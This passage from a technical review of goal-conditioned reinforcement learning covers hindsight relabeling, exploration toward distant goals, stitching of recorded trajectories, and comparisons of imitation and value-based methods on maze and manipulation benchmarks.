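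A second model could estimate V from the same record and flag goals with no recorded arrivals, but it couldn't distinguish impossible goals from possible ones the robot never reached. A million independent trips without an arrival show only, with 95% confidence, that the recorded robot's chance of arriving on any given trip is below about three in a million. Many possible goals are less likely than that to be reached by accident.

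Value functions offer a more direct signal. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2019) uses one to estimate how close the policy will get to a goal in a given time, and plans a sequence of subgoals, each reachable from the one before. HER can learn such estimates because it keeps failed attempts labeled with the goal that was commanded. But the estimates are also extrapolations when the goal is far from anything in the data.

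### What happens when the command is impossible

Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on reachable goals, so their benchmark results don't show what its policies do when given impossible ones. Evidence from other methods suggests that a policy usually still acts in a way that looks purposeful. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) commanded an agent to go to an unreachable position in a maze. The agent seemed to head for it and then got stuck.

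Policies that follow written instructions show a similar problem. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested two versions of the robot model GR00T with instructions for impossible actions. The robot never held still in 400 episodes, and the two versions completed some other task in the scene 61% and 73% of the time. When the instruction named an absent object, one version always started moving and completed a task 63.5% of the time. The paper concludes that something outside the policy must check whether a command is feasible. These policies didn't learn from relabeled states, so the percentages don't transfer to GCSL, but they show that a robot's movement can look competent when it isn't carrying out the instruction.

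*Referring-Aware Visuomotor Policy Learning for Closed-Loop Manipulation* (2026) gave robot-arm policies deliberately bad target points. Its own method, ReV, always followed the guidance when the point was on the body of a camera or inside a pot, even though this conflicted with the task. When the point was under the table or out of reach, ReV and both competing methods scored 0%. The score doesn't show whether the arm stopped, kept trying to reach the point or did the usual task instead. These responses differ greatly in safety, so a test of impossible goals should record what the robot did as well as whether it reached the point.

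### How coverage shrinks with distance

Reachable goals are missing from the data mainly because they are far away. Suppose only one sequence of ten moves leads through a maze to the goal. A robot that chooses among four actions at random will follow it on average once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 trips. A million random trips have a 61% chance of containing at least one success. If the route takes twelve moves, that chance drops to 6%.

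Open floors are easier to cover because many routes lead to the same square, but coverage still falls quickly as the floor grows. A robot moving at random has a one in 936 chance of crossing the five-by-five floor from corner to corner in the fewest possible steps. On a ten-by-ten floor, where the trip takes 18 steps, the chance is about one in 1.4 million.

Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* that even with hindsight relabeling (HER), an agent must come across a goal, or one similar enough to generalize from, before it can learn about that goal. They trained an agent using HER with DDPG to lift a box to various heights. As the required height increased, the agent could no longer learn the task in a reasonable time.

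Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example, with returns as commands, in which the problem is exponential. The agent's first action leads to one of two states. In each state, the right action earns a reward and can be repeated, while a wrong action ends the earnings. The right action earns 1 in the better state, where the recorded agent took it only 10% of the time, and 0.5 in the worse state, where the recorded agent took it half the time.

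To earn a return of 3, the agent needs three right actions in a row in the better state (probability 0.001) or six in the worse state (about 0.016). Most recorded episodes with a return of 3 therefore began with the worse first action, and a policy commanded to get 3 will usually copy it. In an episode of H steps, the same happens for every whole-number return from 1 to H/2. Only returns above H/2 favor the better first action, because the worse state can't produce them. The recorded agent earned such returns with probability at most 10^(−H/2), or one episode in ten billion when H is 20.

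Temporal-difference learning is based on dynamic programming, so it only needs the data to contain the individual transitions. The recorded agent takes the right action on a tenth of its visits to the better state, so a value learner can soon estimate the return from repeating that action, even if the agent never repeated it for long.

Ordinary training errors also do more harm when coverage is low. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' analysis of finite data, the bound on the resulting loss is inversely proportional to coverage. The part of the bound due to limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. They note that a simple, well-structured model can use low-return trajectories to learn about high returns. An operator who commands a goal never reached in the data relies on the same kind of generalization.

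### Extending the record

Collecting new data with an improved policy makes distant goals much easier to find. Suppose the robot in the maze learns to make the first five of the ten moves reliably. If it makes those five and then moves at random, it finds the remaining five about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 tries. Finding the first five at random also took about 1,024 tries, so the two stages together take around 2,000, compared with over a million for a single random search.

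In GCSL, a command can take the robot slightly beyond the states in its data. Even if the robot misses the commanded goal, it may end up in a new state, and relabeling turns the trajectory into an example of how to reach that state. The next round can then start exploring from further out.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a version of GCSL that acted at random throughout training. It learned much more slowly even though it kept collecting new trajectories, so the difference came from where those trajectories went, not from training on a fixed dataset. They concluded that repeatedly collecting data with the current policy is crucial. Their theorem for deterministic dynamics doesn't require this, since it allows any data-collection policy that has some chance of taking every action. But the theorem assumes that the resulting action frequencies are known exactly, and a robot acting at random may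 need millions of trajectories before its data contains any action frequencies for a distant goal.

GCSL still relies mainly on randomness in its policy to reach new states, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to trajectories that reached unfamiliar ones. The evenly spread goals in their benchmark also made exploration easier, because at each stage of training some of them were probably just beyond the agent's current ability. An operator who commands only one distant goal doesn't provide these intermediate goals.

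### Practicing at the edge

An agent can also choose its own practice goals, but it often can't draw them evenly from all possible goals because it doesn't know which goals are possible. If goals are camera images, for example, almost no random arrangement of pixels shows a real scene. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) therefore builds the goal distribution from states the agent has already visited.

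If the agent drew its goals in proportion to past visits, it would mostly return to where it started. Skew-Fit corrects for this by weighting each visited state by p(s)^α, where p(s) is the state's estimated frequency and α lies between −1 and 0. It then trains a goal-generating model on the weighted states. With α = −1 and accurate estimates, every visited state becomes an equally likely goal.

Pitis and colleagues go further with their method, MEGA. It draws 100 candidates from the goals the agent has achieved, discards those that the value function rates as too hard, and commands the one in the least-visited area. Once the agent arrives, it acts more randomly, so that it searches the surroundings. A simple record of 1,000 arrivals on three squares shows the difference, with accurate frequencies and no discarded candidates:

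| Square | Recorded arrivals | Goals copied from the record | Skew-Fit, α = −1 | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start | 900 | 90% | 33% | 0% |
| Further out | 90 | 9% | 33% | 37% |
| At the edge | 10 | 1% | 33% | 63% |

Sampling goals uniformly becomes less efficient as the explored area grows. The border makes up 19% of the squares in a 20-by-20 block but only 8% in a 50-by-50 block, so most practice goals lie inside territory the agent already knows.

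Pong and colleagues prove that Skew-Fit's goal distribution approaches a uniform distribution over all valid states. The proof assumes, among other things, that the policy has some chance of ending in any valid state and that its final states are at least as varied as its goals. A policy that ignored its goals and stayed put would violate the second assumption, so the theorem already assumes a good deal of competence.

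With Skew-Fit, a simulated four-legged robot made significant progress in a labyrinth where HER and four other methods did not. A physical robot arm using Skew-Fit learned to open a door from camera images alone, without any goals from a person. It opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half, whereas the same learner without Skew-Fit only began to open it after five hours.

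Pitis and colleagues compared ways of choosing goals on four tasks that HER with DDPG couldn't solve. In a two-dimensional maze, only MEGA and its variant OMEGA succeeded within a million steps. The best earlier method needed about 7.5 million, and the researchers estimated the speedup at almost a hundredfold. Both methods also learned to stack two blocks without demonstrations. A baseline that sampled past goals evenly, as Skew-Fit does, explored more slowly, but Pitis and colleagues used their own version of it and ran only three seeds per method.

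OMEGA adds a way to return to the goals that the operator actually wants. It commands one of them with probability

1 / max(KL(desired ‖ achieved) − 3, 1)

and otherwise chooses a goal as MEGA does. While some desired goals are entirely missing from the achieved ones, the KL divergence is infinite and the probability is zero. Once the divergence falls to 4, the agent practices only the desired goals.

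In the block-stacking task, MEGA's performance began to deteriorate after about five million steps because the agent had started to pursue goals off the edge of the table. The value function was supposed to screen out goals that were too hard, but it didn't screen out enough of the off-table ones. Pitis and colleagues also warn that an agent choosing its own goals may choose unsafe ones.

All these experiments used value learners. GCSL could use the same goal-selection rules, since they only change which trajectories the agent collects, but it would need a separate model to estimate which goals are too hard. In a random environment, more varied commands could also worsen the averaging problem that Eysenbach and colleagues identified.

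### Commanding only the hard goal

Pitis and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't pursue goals it cannot yet reach. Liu and colleagues found that for one algorithm, commanding nothing else worked better. The algorithm, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains one network to represent a state and action as a vector φ(s, a) and another to represent a possible future state as a vector ψ(g). Training raises their inner product for states that the trajectory later visited and lowers it for states drawn at random. With enough data, the result is

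φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = log Q(s, a, g) − log p(g)

where p(g) is the overall frequency of g among future states. The policy learns to choose actions with a high product. Liu and colleagues changed only the data collection, so that the agent always received the same difficult goal. The policy still trained on many relabeled goals, and it did worse when they restricted its training to the single goal.

The agent trained on three simulated robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze, without rewards or demonstrations. A random policy never succeeded on any arm task in 75 million steps. The agent's first success took an average of 3,197 trials for putting a lid on a box, 9,329 for moving a block between bins, and 15,895 for inserting a peg. Before its first success, it had already learned to move its gripper, then push objects, then pick them up. It outperformed an agent trained with the same algorithm on a hand-designed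 mixture of easy and hard goals.

This doesn't refute Pitis and colleagues' advice for HER. When Liu and colleagues commanded a single goal with other learners, including one that used HER, those learners rarely reached it. The contrastive method also explored poorly when a single network replaced the inner product of two vectors. Liu and colleagues concluded that the representations drove the exploration but couldn't explain how.

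Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They show that, under an assumption about how well training aligns the vectors, the policy maximizes the similarity, as measured by ψ, between the states it will visit and the goal. At first every state looks similar to the goal. Training then has to tell the visited states apart, and whatever they all share with the goal doesn't help with that, so their similarity to the goal declines. Unvisited states still look similar to the goal, so the agent heads for them. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route become similar to the goal again, and the agent keeps to that route.

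The researchers tested this by changing the representations directly. When they gave a patch of a four-room maze the goal's own vector, the agent often detoured into the patch, even on trips that reached the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite vector, the agent found routes that avoided it. A version without neural networks explored in the same way on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but it needed about a hundred times as many samples when a table of separate similarity scores replaced the vectors. The efficiency therefore seems to come from states sharing a compact representation, because lowering the similarity of one state also affects others.

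In another experiment, the goal was a random vector that matched no state. The agent still moved through the rooms, and each room lost its similarity to the goal as the agent explored it. This result is more encouraging than Liu and colleagues' test with an impossible goal, in which the agent left much of the maze unexplored. But the random-vector test used the simplified version with known dynamics, and Bastankhah and colleagues have no formal guarantee of how quickly the method explores. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) removes the goal and uses a similar contrastive model to reward the agent for visiting states from which it is hard to predict what comes next.

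GCSL has no mechanism that makes a robot less likely to return to a place after a failed visit. A robot that always takes the most probable action can therefore repeat the same failed trip indefinitely, much like the spoiled policy in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

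## Combining parts of different trajectories

The recorded trajectories can together cover the whole route to a goal even if no single trajectory does. For example, some may go from A to B and others from B to C. If an operator commands the robot to go from A to C, *stitching* means joining the two parts to reach C.

Suppose again that every recorded trip stayed within the three western columns of the floor or within the three eastern ones. With enough wandering, this record covers 400 of the 600 pairs of distinct squares. The other 200 pairs all lead from the two columns on one side to the two on the other, and only a robot that can stitch trips together will complete those journeys. The benefit grows with the number of places. If ten rooms open onto one hall, there are only 20 kinds of trip between a room and the hall, but they can be combined into 90 different journeys from one room to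 another.

### Passing value back through B

Let A be (1,3), B be (3,3) and C be (5,3) on the dry floor. A value learner gets a reward of 1 for arriving at C and discounts with γ = 0.98. From the eastern trips it learns that going east is worth 1 from (4,3) and 0.98 from (3,3). The western trips include the move from (2,3) to (3,3). Q-learning needs only the best value available at (3,3) to update the value of that move. Going east is therefore worth 0.96 from (2,3) and 0.94 from (1,3). A robot that follows these values gets from A to C, although no recorded trip did.

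However, the learner must update the western moves with C as the goal. HER's *future* strategy never labels them with C, because it takes its goals from later in the same trajectory. The label has to come from a command to go to C or from goals drawn at random from the whole record.

Imitation can't use such labels because it treats every action in its data as correct. If we labeled the western moves with C at random, it would copy the moves west as readily as the moves east. Its ordinary examples pair a state with a later state from the same trip, and none pairs A with C, so what the policy does at A when given C as the goal depends entirely on how the network generalizes.

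### Pairs that no amount of data contains

In *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) worked out what kind of generalization is needed to combine parts of different trajectories. They point out that researchers use "stitching" for several abilities, including finding rare short routes with less data and evaluating policies that differ from the recorded one. They study only the ability to reach a goal from a state that never occurs in the same trajectory as that goal.

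They assume that several policies produced the data, that each trip followed one policy from start to finish, and that the record doesn't show which. Suppose that on our grid, half the trips run straight east from (1,3) to (5,3) and the rest run straight north from (3,1) to (3,5). The two routes cross at (3,3). A policy cloned from this record without a goal input goes east or north with equal probability at the crossing, so half of its trips from (3,1) end at (5,3). No recorded trip goes from (3,1) to (5,3), and none would even if the record were infinitely long.

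Ghugare and colleagues define *combinatorial generalization* by comparing a goal-conditioned policy's success on two sets of pairs:

success on pairs (s, g) where the cloned policy gets from s to g − success on pairs (s, g) where a single recorded trip gets from s to g

A policy that generalizes in this sense does about equally well on both sets of state-goal pairs. The two sets differ even though the cloned policy visits each state as often, on average, as the recorded policies did. The usual guarantees of supervised learning cover only new examples from the training distribution.

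The crossing routes also show why a good fit doesn't help. At least two simple rules predict every recorded action perfectly:

- "On (3,1), go north", whatever the goal is
- "If the goal is (5,3), go east", wherever the robot is

If the network learns to go north from (3,1) regardless of the goal, a robot commanded to reach (5,3) gets to the crossing. The record contains examples of going east from there to (5,3), so the robot reaches its goal. If the network instead learns to go east for that goal from any position, the robot drives along the southern wall to (5,1) and gets stuck. Both rules have zero training error, so the training loss doesn't favor either one.

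Ghugare and colleagues saw both outcomes when they trained Decision Transformer on a five-state problem with the same structure. In three of ten random seeds, the model ignored the goal at the starting state and succeeded. In the other seven, it ignored the state and failed. When they changed the recorded policies so that the right action at the start depended on the goal, all ten seeds failed. In a seven-state problem where the only available shortcut was to ignore the goal, all ten seeds succeeded, but none did after the researchers removed it. Some apparent stitching therefore comes from a policy that ignores the goal.

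### Old benchmarks, more data and deeper networks

D4RL, a widely used collection of fixed datasets, includes mazes meant to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test pairs in these mazes were already in the training data. The recorded agent's direction also tended to depend on its position, so a model could often ignore the goal. Along the top row of the smallest maze, for example, the agent always went right. Ghugare and colleagues suggest that these features of the data explain the excellent results of outcome-conditioned imitation on these mazes, including those of RvS, the two-layer network that Emmons and colleagues trained.

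The new data came from the same mazes, using a rolling ball and a four-legged robot in three maze sizes each. Each recorded policy stayed in its own region, with random starts and goals, and the regions overlapped only slightly. The tests used two to six start-goal pairs per maze, with the start and goal in different regions. Both RvS and Decision Transformer struggled on these tests.

In the ball mazes, giving Decision Transformer ten times as much data (10 million transitions) hardly improved its success on the new pairs. Adding layers beyond its standard three made no difference either.

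Deeper networks have improved another goal-reaching method, contrastive reinforcement learning. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025) used networks with up to 1,024 layers, when most work in the field used between two and five. Performance on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks improved by a factor of 2 to 50, and the agents learned qualitatively different behaviors.

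This doesn't show that depth would help imitation to stitch. The agents in that study explored from scratch and collected their own data, so a better network could also lead them to better data. An imitator trained on a fixed dataset can't collect better data. A deeper network might happen to learn a better rule for the crossing routes, but the training loss doesn't favor one. The test with Decision Transformer supports this, although it doesn't show what would happen with hundreds of layers.

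### Borrowing goals from other trips

Ghugare and colleagues create the missing pairs with *temporal data augmentation*. They first sort all recorded states into clusters of nearby states. During training, they take an ordinary example (s, a, g) and, half of the time, change its goal. To do this, they pick a state w from the same cluster as g, usually on a different trip, and replace g with a state that came later on w's trip.

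For the western and eastern trips, an ordinary example is "from (1,3), go east to reach (3,3)". Another trip passed through (3,3) and later reached (5,3), so the augmented example is "from (1,3), go east to reach (5,3)", which is the pair that was missing. The augmentation takes about five extra lines of code and doesn't need a value function.

With augmentation, RvS improved on five of the six maze tasks. It also improved on all four tasks with images as input, while Decision Transformer improved on three. One of the image tasks required the agent to collect two keys, though each recorded policy had collected only one. The largest gain was a 2.5-fold increase in success.

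The method depends on a distance measure that treats two states as close only when the agent can easily get from one to the other. Otherwise, two squares on opposite sides of a wall may fall into the same cluster, and the augmented example then describes a route through the wall. Plain distance between images worked surprisingly well in the experiments, but the researchers don't expect it to work in general.

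Each augmentation also joins only two trips, so a journey that needs eight parts would still depend on generalization. The method doesn't check whether the combined route is sensible. Suppose a western trip went south from (2,5) on its way to (3,3), and an eastern trip started at (3,3) and later reached (3,5). The augmented data might then give south as the direction from (2,5) to (3,5), even though (3,5) is the next square to the east, and imitation would copy the detour.

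### Plain imitation on OGBench

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, built a benchmark with datasets made for testing stitching. In its *stitch* datasets for mazes, each recorded trip covers at most four cells, while the test journeys can require joining up to eight trips. The researchers compared plain goal-conditioned imitation with five methods that learn values:

- GCIVL and GCIQL estimate the best value that the recorded actions can achieve.
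- QRL learns a *quasimetric*, a distance that may differ by direction but never makes the route through B shorter than the direct distance from A to C.
- CRL is a version of contrastive reinforcement learning for fixed data. It estimates values under the recorded behavior, without passing them back from step to step.
- HIQL uses the same value function as GCIVL, but one policy chooses a sub-goal and another heads for it.

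The table gives average success in percent over five test goals. The last row averages over all 13 stitch datasets in which the agent observes its position and joints directly, so it leaves out the task with images.

| Stitch dataset | Imitation | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, large maze | 7 | 12 | 31 | 84 | 0 | 13 |
| Point, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
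| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 45 | 44 | 29 | 59 | 53 | 94 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 29 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 36 | 88 |
| Four-legged robot with a ball, open arena | 24 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze, images | 67 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 69 | 87 |
| Average of 13 datasets | 15 | 20 | 11 | 27 | 11 | 35 |

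Imitation and most of the value methods do poorly. On average, imitation beats both GCIQL and CRL, and it has the highest score of any method in the ball-dribbling task. In the medium maze with image observations, it succeeds 67% of the time, while three of the value methods succeed 6% of the time or less.

A method that can stitch may still score low, because the agent must also control its legs and recognize its position. Park and colleagues therefore compare each method's results on the stitch datasets with its results on *navigate* datasets, which contain long journeys through the same mazes. For the four-legged robot in the large maze, CRL's score falls from 83% to 11% without the long journeys, and HIQL's falls from 91% to 67%. They conclude that methods that estimate the best achievable values are better at stitching than methods that estimate the value of the recorded behavior.

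Imitation sometimes does better after training on the short trips than on the long journeys, the opposite of the expected result. In the medium maze, its success rate rises from 29% with the long journeys to 45% with the short trips for the four-legged robot, and from 8% to 29% for the humanoid. The long trajectories visited one random goal after another, so they often reached a state far ahead by a detour, and the policy probably learned the detour. The short trips are more direct, and a policy that learns from them to move straight toward nearby goals may make good progress toward distant ones by doing the same.

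### Sub-goals and advantage weights

HIQL and GCIVL share a value function, so the difference in their results shows how much success depends on how they turn values into actions. On the stitch dataset for the humanoid in the medium maze, GCIVL's single policy succeeds 12% of the time, while HIQL's two policies together succeed 88% of the time. A likely reason is that one good step toward a goal 500 steps away shortens the journey by only 0.2%, which is easily lost in the network's errors, while choosing a sub-goal 25 steps closer shortens it by 5%. The values then only have to rank sub-goals, and the second policy only has to reach a nearby one.

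TraIL, a 2023 extension of GCSL, learns to predict sub-goals as well as actions from relabeled trajectories, without estimating values. A sub-goal is closer than the final goal, so the training data usually contains more examples of reaching it. But each start and goal used to train the predictor come from the same trajectory. When the command is to go from A to C, that pair is as new to the predictor as it is to the policy, and the predictor has not been trained to propose B.

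Weighted GCSL (WGCSL), from 2022, adds a learned value function to imitation. It gives each relabeled example a weight that grows with the estimated advantage of the recorded action. This should help the policy favor direct trips from A to C over roundabout ones when the record contains both. If the record contains no trip from A to C, there is no example to weight. Even if the value function has learned that going east from A leads to C, the policy can benefit only if the training data also pair states with goals from other trajectories.

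### Representations that place C near B

*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) changes how the network represents states instead of changing the training examples. Its method, BYOL-γ, trains an encoder that turns each state into a vector and a predictor that estimates the vector of a later state in the same trajectory. The number of steps ahead is drawn from a geometric distribution, so near states are more likely than distant ones. The network learns this prediction task alongside ordinary imitation.

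If C often follows B in the recorded trajectories, prediction is easier when φ(B) and φ(C) are similar. At A, a policy given φ(C) then acts much as it would if given φ(B) and heads for B, because it has many examples of going from A to B. Once at B, it has examples of reaching C. The robot combines the two parts without comparing routes or choosing B as a sub-goal.

Contrastive training can also produce representations of this kind, but it pushes randomly paired states apart. Since A and C never occur on the same trip, they can only be paired at random, so training makes their representations less similar. BYOL-γ has no loss term that pushes states apart. It doesn't use temporal-difference learning either, so any connection between A and C comes from both being related to B in the same set of vectors.

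The researchers prove that, for a single recorded policy, the vectors approximate how often the agent will visit each later state. The proof needs several restrictive assumptions, including that moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back.

BYOL-γ raised the average success rate of imitation from 26% to 35% on eight OGBench datasets, seven of which test stitching. The humanoid's success rate in the medium maze rose from 29% to 51%. A version that predicted only the next step averaged 26%, no better than plain imitation, so the improvement depended on predicting further ahead. Imitation averaged 32% with an auxiliary task based on temporal-difference learning and 27% with a contrastive one.

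These gains are probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers tried four weights for the auxiliary task and reported the best result for each dataset. They also compared BYOL-γ mainly with methods that use a single policy. HIQL averages 57% on the same eight datasets in the OGBench results.

BYOL-γ helped less with images, where the average rose only from 34% to 37%. In the giant maze, it never reached the most distant goals. Tests with intermediate goals along the route, meant to find where the policies began to fail, showed that success fell for every method once the goal was more than four cells away, the length of the longest training trips. It fell most slowly for BYOL-γ. We should expect this decline if the robot relies on C looking similar to B, because that similarity weakens with every additional trip between them.

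### Imagining goals that no trip reached

*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) returns to adding examples, but uses a model to generate the goals. Given a state and an action, a *geometric horizon model* samples a state that the agent might visit later. The method, TD-Aug, trains such a model, then trains a policy by imitation, with half of the goals being real later states and half coming from the model.

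To produce states beyond the end of a recorded trip, the model must learn from its own predictions. After a move from s to s′, one possible future state is s′ itself. Any later state must also be a possible future state of s′, so the model can use its own output for s′ as a training target for s. On the grid, the model learns from the eastern trips that (5,3) is a possible future state of (3,3). From the western move from (2,3) to (3,3), it then learns that (5,3) is also a possible future state of (2,3). Q-learning passes values back through B in the same way that this model passes back states.

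Errors can build up when the model uses its own predictions too often. With γ = 0.998, the model predicts 500 steps ahead on average, and if it advanced one recorded step at a time, it would use its own predictions about 499 times per sample. TD-Aug follows the recorded trajectory for a random number of steps, around 100 on average, before using the model's prediction. If the trajectories are long enough, the model then uses its own predictions only about four times per sample. This introduces some bias because recorded trajectories follow only one policy and end early, but the samples were much better.

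The main test used four point mazes, with three random seeds per method:

| Training goals for the imitation policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| Real later states only | 31% |
| Model trained only on real later states | 37% |
| Model that relies on itself after every step | 45% |
| Model that predicts one step at a time | 46% |
| Goals borrowed through clusters | 50% |
| TD-Aug | 79% |

A generative model isn't enough by itself. When it learned only from real later states, it produced more goals at the distances that the policy had already practiced, and success hardly changed. In the giant maze, the policy trained with TD-Aug succeeded 54% of the time, as often as QRL, while ordinary imitation never succeeded. It also did much better than QRL in a maze with random teleporters, 66% against 2%. (The researchers collected the point-maze data again because the original trips often ended with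 the agent idling at its goal, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the OGBench table.)

TD-Aug also helped on manipulation tasks in which each recorded trajectory contained a single action, such as moving one cube or pressing one button, while the tests required several. It raised the average success rate of imitation from 13% to 52%, above the 44% that ordinary imitation achieved with long recorded sequences. The success rate for moving three cubes was still only 31%.

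The improvement with images, from 29% to 56%, is less impressive because the 29% came from a policy that read compressed images, and a standard imitation policy already scored 45%. CRL also reached 56%, and HIQL reached 69%. In the large maze, TD-Aug succeeded only 28% of the time. The researchers consider it an open problem to train such models on realistic robot data, where much of the environment is hidden.

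They also prove that if the model were exact and supplied all the goals, TD-Aug would learn to imitate the recorded actions, with each action weighted by Q(s, a, g) and the goal drawn independently of the state. This again gives the Bayes formula, βQ/V, but Q now describes a robot that can switch from one recorded policy to another whenever their routes meet. Q is therefore positive for going from A to C, so stitching becomes possible. The formula still favors common actions, though, and one round of training improves the recorded behavior only once. Imagined goals would change nothing in the example with X and Y, because it involves a single decision.

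TD-Aug replaces the value function with a generative model but still needs temporal-difference learning. Ghugare and colleagues' clusters and BYOL-γ work without it, but both give weaker results on long journeys.

### Whether stitching separates pursuit from replay

The robot can't get from A to C by replaying whole trips, but a success can still have several causes. In the three successful seeds of the five-state problem, the model had stopped using the goal at the starting state. We can detect this by commanding a different goal from the same state, as in the goal-sensitivity test.

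Smooth interpolation is harder to rule out. On an open floor, a network that has learned to go east for goals further east will get from (1,3) to (5,3) without having learned that the western and eastern trips connect. If we put back the wall with a gap at its northern end, the rule of going east fails, while a robot that has learned how the trips connect will go north first. BYOL-γ, which does no planning, might still pass this test because states on either side of the gap have similar representations.

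A failure to stitch is also ambiguous evidence about whether a method pursues goals. GCIQL compares actions by their estimated consequences, which seems closer to pursuing a goal than imitation does, yet it scored lower than plain imitation on average. In the OGBench comparison, five of the six methods never succeeded in the giant point maze, but QRL succeeded 50% of the time, so the data were sufficient. CRL also has a value function, but trains it on the same pairs that imitation uses. When Lawson and colleagues trained that value function with imagined goals, CRL's average success in the point mazes rose from 4% to 36%.

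The same change in goals let a value learner stitch in that experiment and an imitator stitch in TD-Aug. Stitching therefore depends heavily on whether training connects states from different trips, and much less on whether the policy compares actions when it runs. A policy that reliably stitches long journeys around obstacles and changes its route with the goal does more than replay individual trips, but we have to look at its training to find out how.

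## States, returns and instructions as goals

Whether an operator commands a state or a return matters, but partly for reasons that have little to do with the difference between the two. The gambling example went wrong with a return as the command, while many of imitation's best results came from policies that took a state as the goal. That contrast alone doesn't show that an operator should simply command states.

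Suppose the robot on the dry floor earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the eastern column. It starts at (1,3) and has eight steps, so the most it can earn is 5, by driving straight east and staying in that column. A robot that moves at random earns nothing on 94% of its trips and 5 on about one trip in 809.

We can relabel any random trip with the square it reached or the return it earned. Relabeling with squares turns nearly all the trips into useful examples, because an operator may want the robot on any of the 25 squares. But nearly all the trips earned 0, so relabeling with returns mainly gives examples of a result that an operator hardly ever wants.

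When goals are states, an operator can also confirm a label by comparing two squares, without a reward function, and usually knows which squares exist. It's harder to know which returns the robot can achieve. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target return separately for each task and regard choosing it without test runs as an open problem.

Nearby squares also tend to require similar actions. From (1,3), the routes to (5,3) and (5,4) both lead mostly east, so examples of one trip help with the other. But similar returns can require very different behavior. Emmons and colleagues trained a return-conditioned policy on data from two simulated walkers, one mediocre and one expert. The policy could imitate either walker but could not perform at a level between them. It achieved a return of about 70 when commanded to reach 100, and about 105 when commanded to reach 110.

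### Goals and returns in the same mazes

Emmons and colleagues compared the two kinds of command on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to reach a particular place in a maze, and on Kitchen, in which a robot arm has to complete several household tasks. The goal-conditioned policy received the target location in the maze, or a state of the kitchen with every task done. The return-conditioned policy received a target for the average reward over the remaining steps. They also tested plain cloning, and cloning of only the best trips. In AntMaze the best trips were all those that succeeded, and in Kitchen they were the top 10% by return. Scores run from roughly 0 to 100:

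| Data | Plain cloning | Best trips only | Return as command | Goal as command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, small maze (2 datasets) | 50.1 | 53.3 | 67.3 | 63.2 |
| AntMaze, medium and large mazes (4 datasets) | 0.0 | 35.4 | 4.9 | 48.7 |
| AntMaze, average of all 6 | 16.7 | 41.4 | 25.6 | 53.5 |
| Kitchen, average of 3 datasets | 51.5 | 36.7 | 1.0 | 54.0 |

Goal conditioning did clearly better overall, but not on every dataset. On one small-maze dataset, it scored 60.9 and return conditioning scored 70.1. In Kitchen, it was barely better than plain cloning, and it did worse on the dataset in which people completed every task in order (50.2 against 65.0).

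The AntMaze reward depends only on whether the robot reaches the target, so both commands specify the same task. They differ in what the network can learn from trips that missed the target. If a trip to another corner of the maze is labeled with where it ended, it shows how to reach that corner, and the network can use it to learn about nearby places. If the trip is labeled with its return, it gets a 0 like every other miss.

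That doesn't explain the whole gap. Cloning only the successful trips also uses only the return, yet it scored 35.4 in the larger mazes, where return conditioning scored 4.9. The returns therefore contained enough information to pick out good trips, but the network used it poorly when given the return as an input. In Kitchen, the extra input lowered the score, which was 51.5 with the same data without it. One possible cause is the target of 110, which was probably higher than almost any return in the Kitchen data.

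Emmons and colleagues suggest that the spatial information in a goal helps the policy generalize. Ghugare and colleagues later found that most test pairs in these mazes were already in the training data, so the result may depend less on generalization than it first appeared. Emmons and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison favors the goal-conditioned policy, because someone has to know how the reward is defined to turn it into a goal.

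The results on random data fit the argument about coverage. On the five tasks from Ghosh and colleagues, goal-conditioned imitation of random behavior reached 62% of goals on average, while GCSL, which collected its own data, reached 58% with the same number of steps. On random locomotion data, return-conditioned imitation scored 3.8, barely above plain cloning's 2.9, while conservative Q-learning scored 10.1. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

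### A return can be part of the state

The distinction between states and returns depends on what we include in the state. Suppose the robot's state includes both its square and the reward it has earned so far. Every trip then ends in a state such as "(5,3), with 2 earned", and commanding a return of 5 means commanding any final state in which the robot has earned 5.

Štrupl and colleagues use this construction to treat both kinds of command in one framework. A *goal map* ρ takes the final state and gives the achieved goal, and the agent succeeds if ρ(s) = g when the horizon reaches zero. If ρ returns the whole state, the goal is a state. If the state includes the accumulated reward and ρ returns only that part, the goal is a return. (We can also go the other way, as earlier sections did, by giving a reward of 1 for finishing on the goal.)

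So a return is a fact about the final state, just as a square is, and anyone with the record can check it. States still have advantages in coverage and generalization, but these come from how the data are distributed. Random trips end on many different squares and mostly earn the same return. Some states are rare too. The goal at the end of the ten-move route through the maze came up about once in a million random trips, far less often than a return of 5. Generalizing between states can also be hard, because nearby squares on opposite sides of a wall can call for very different actions.

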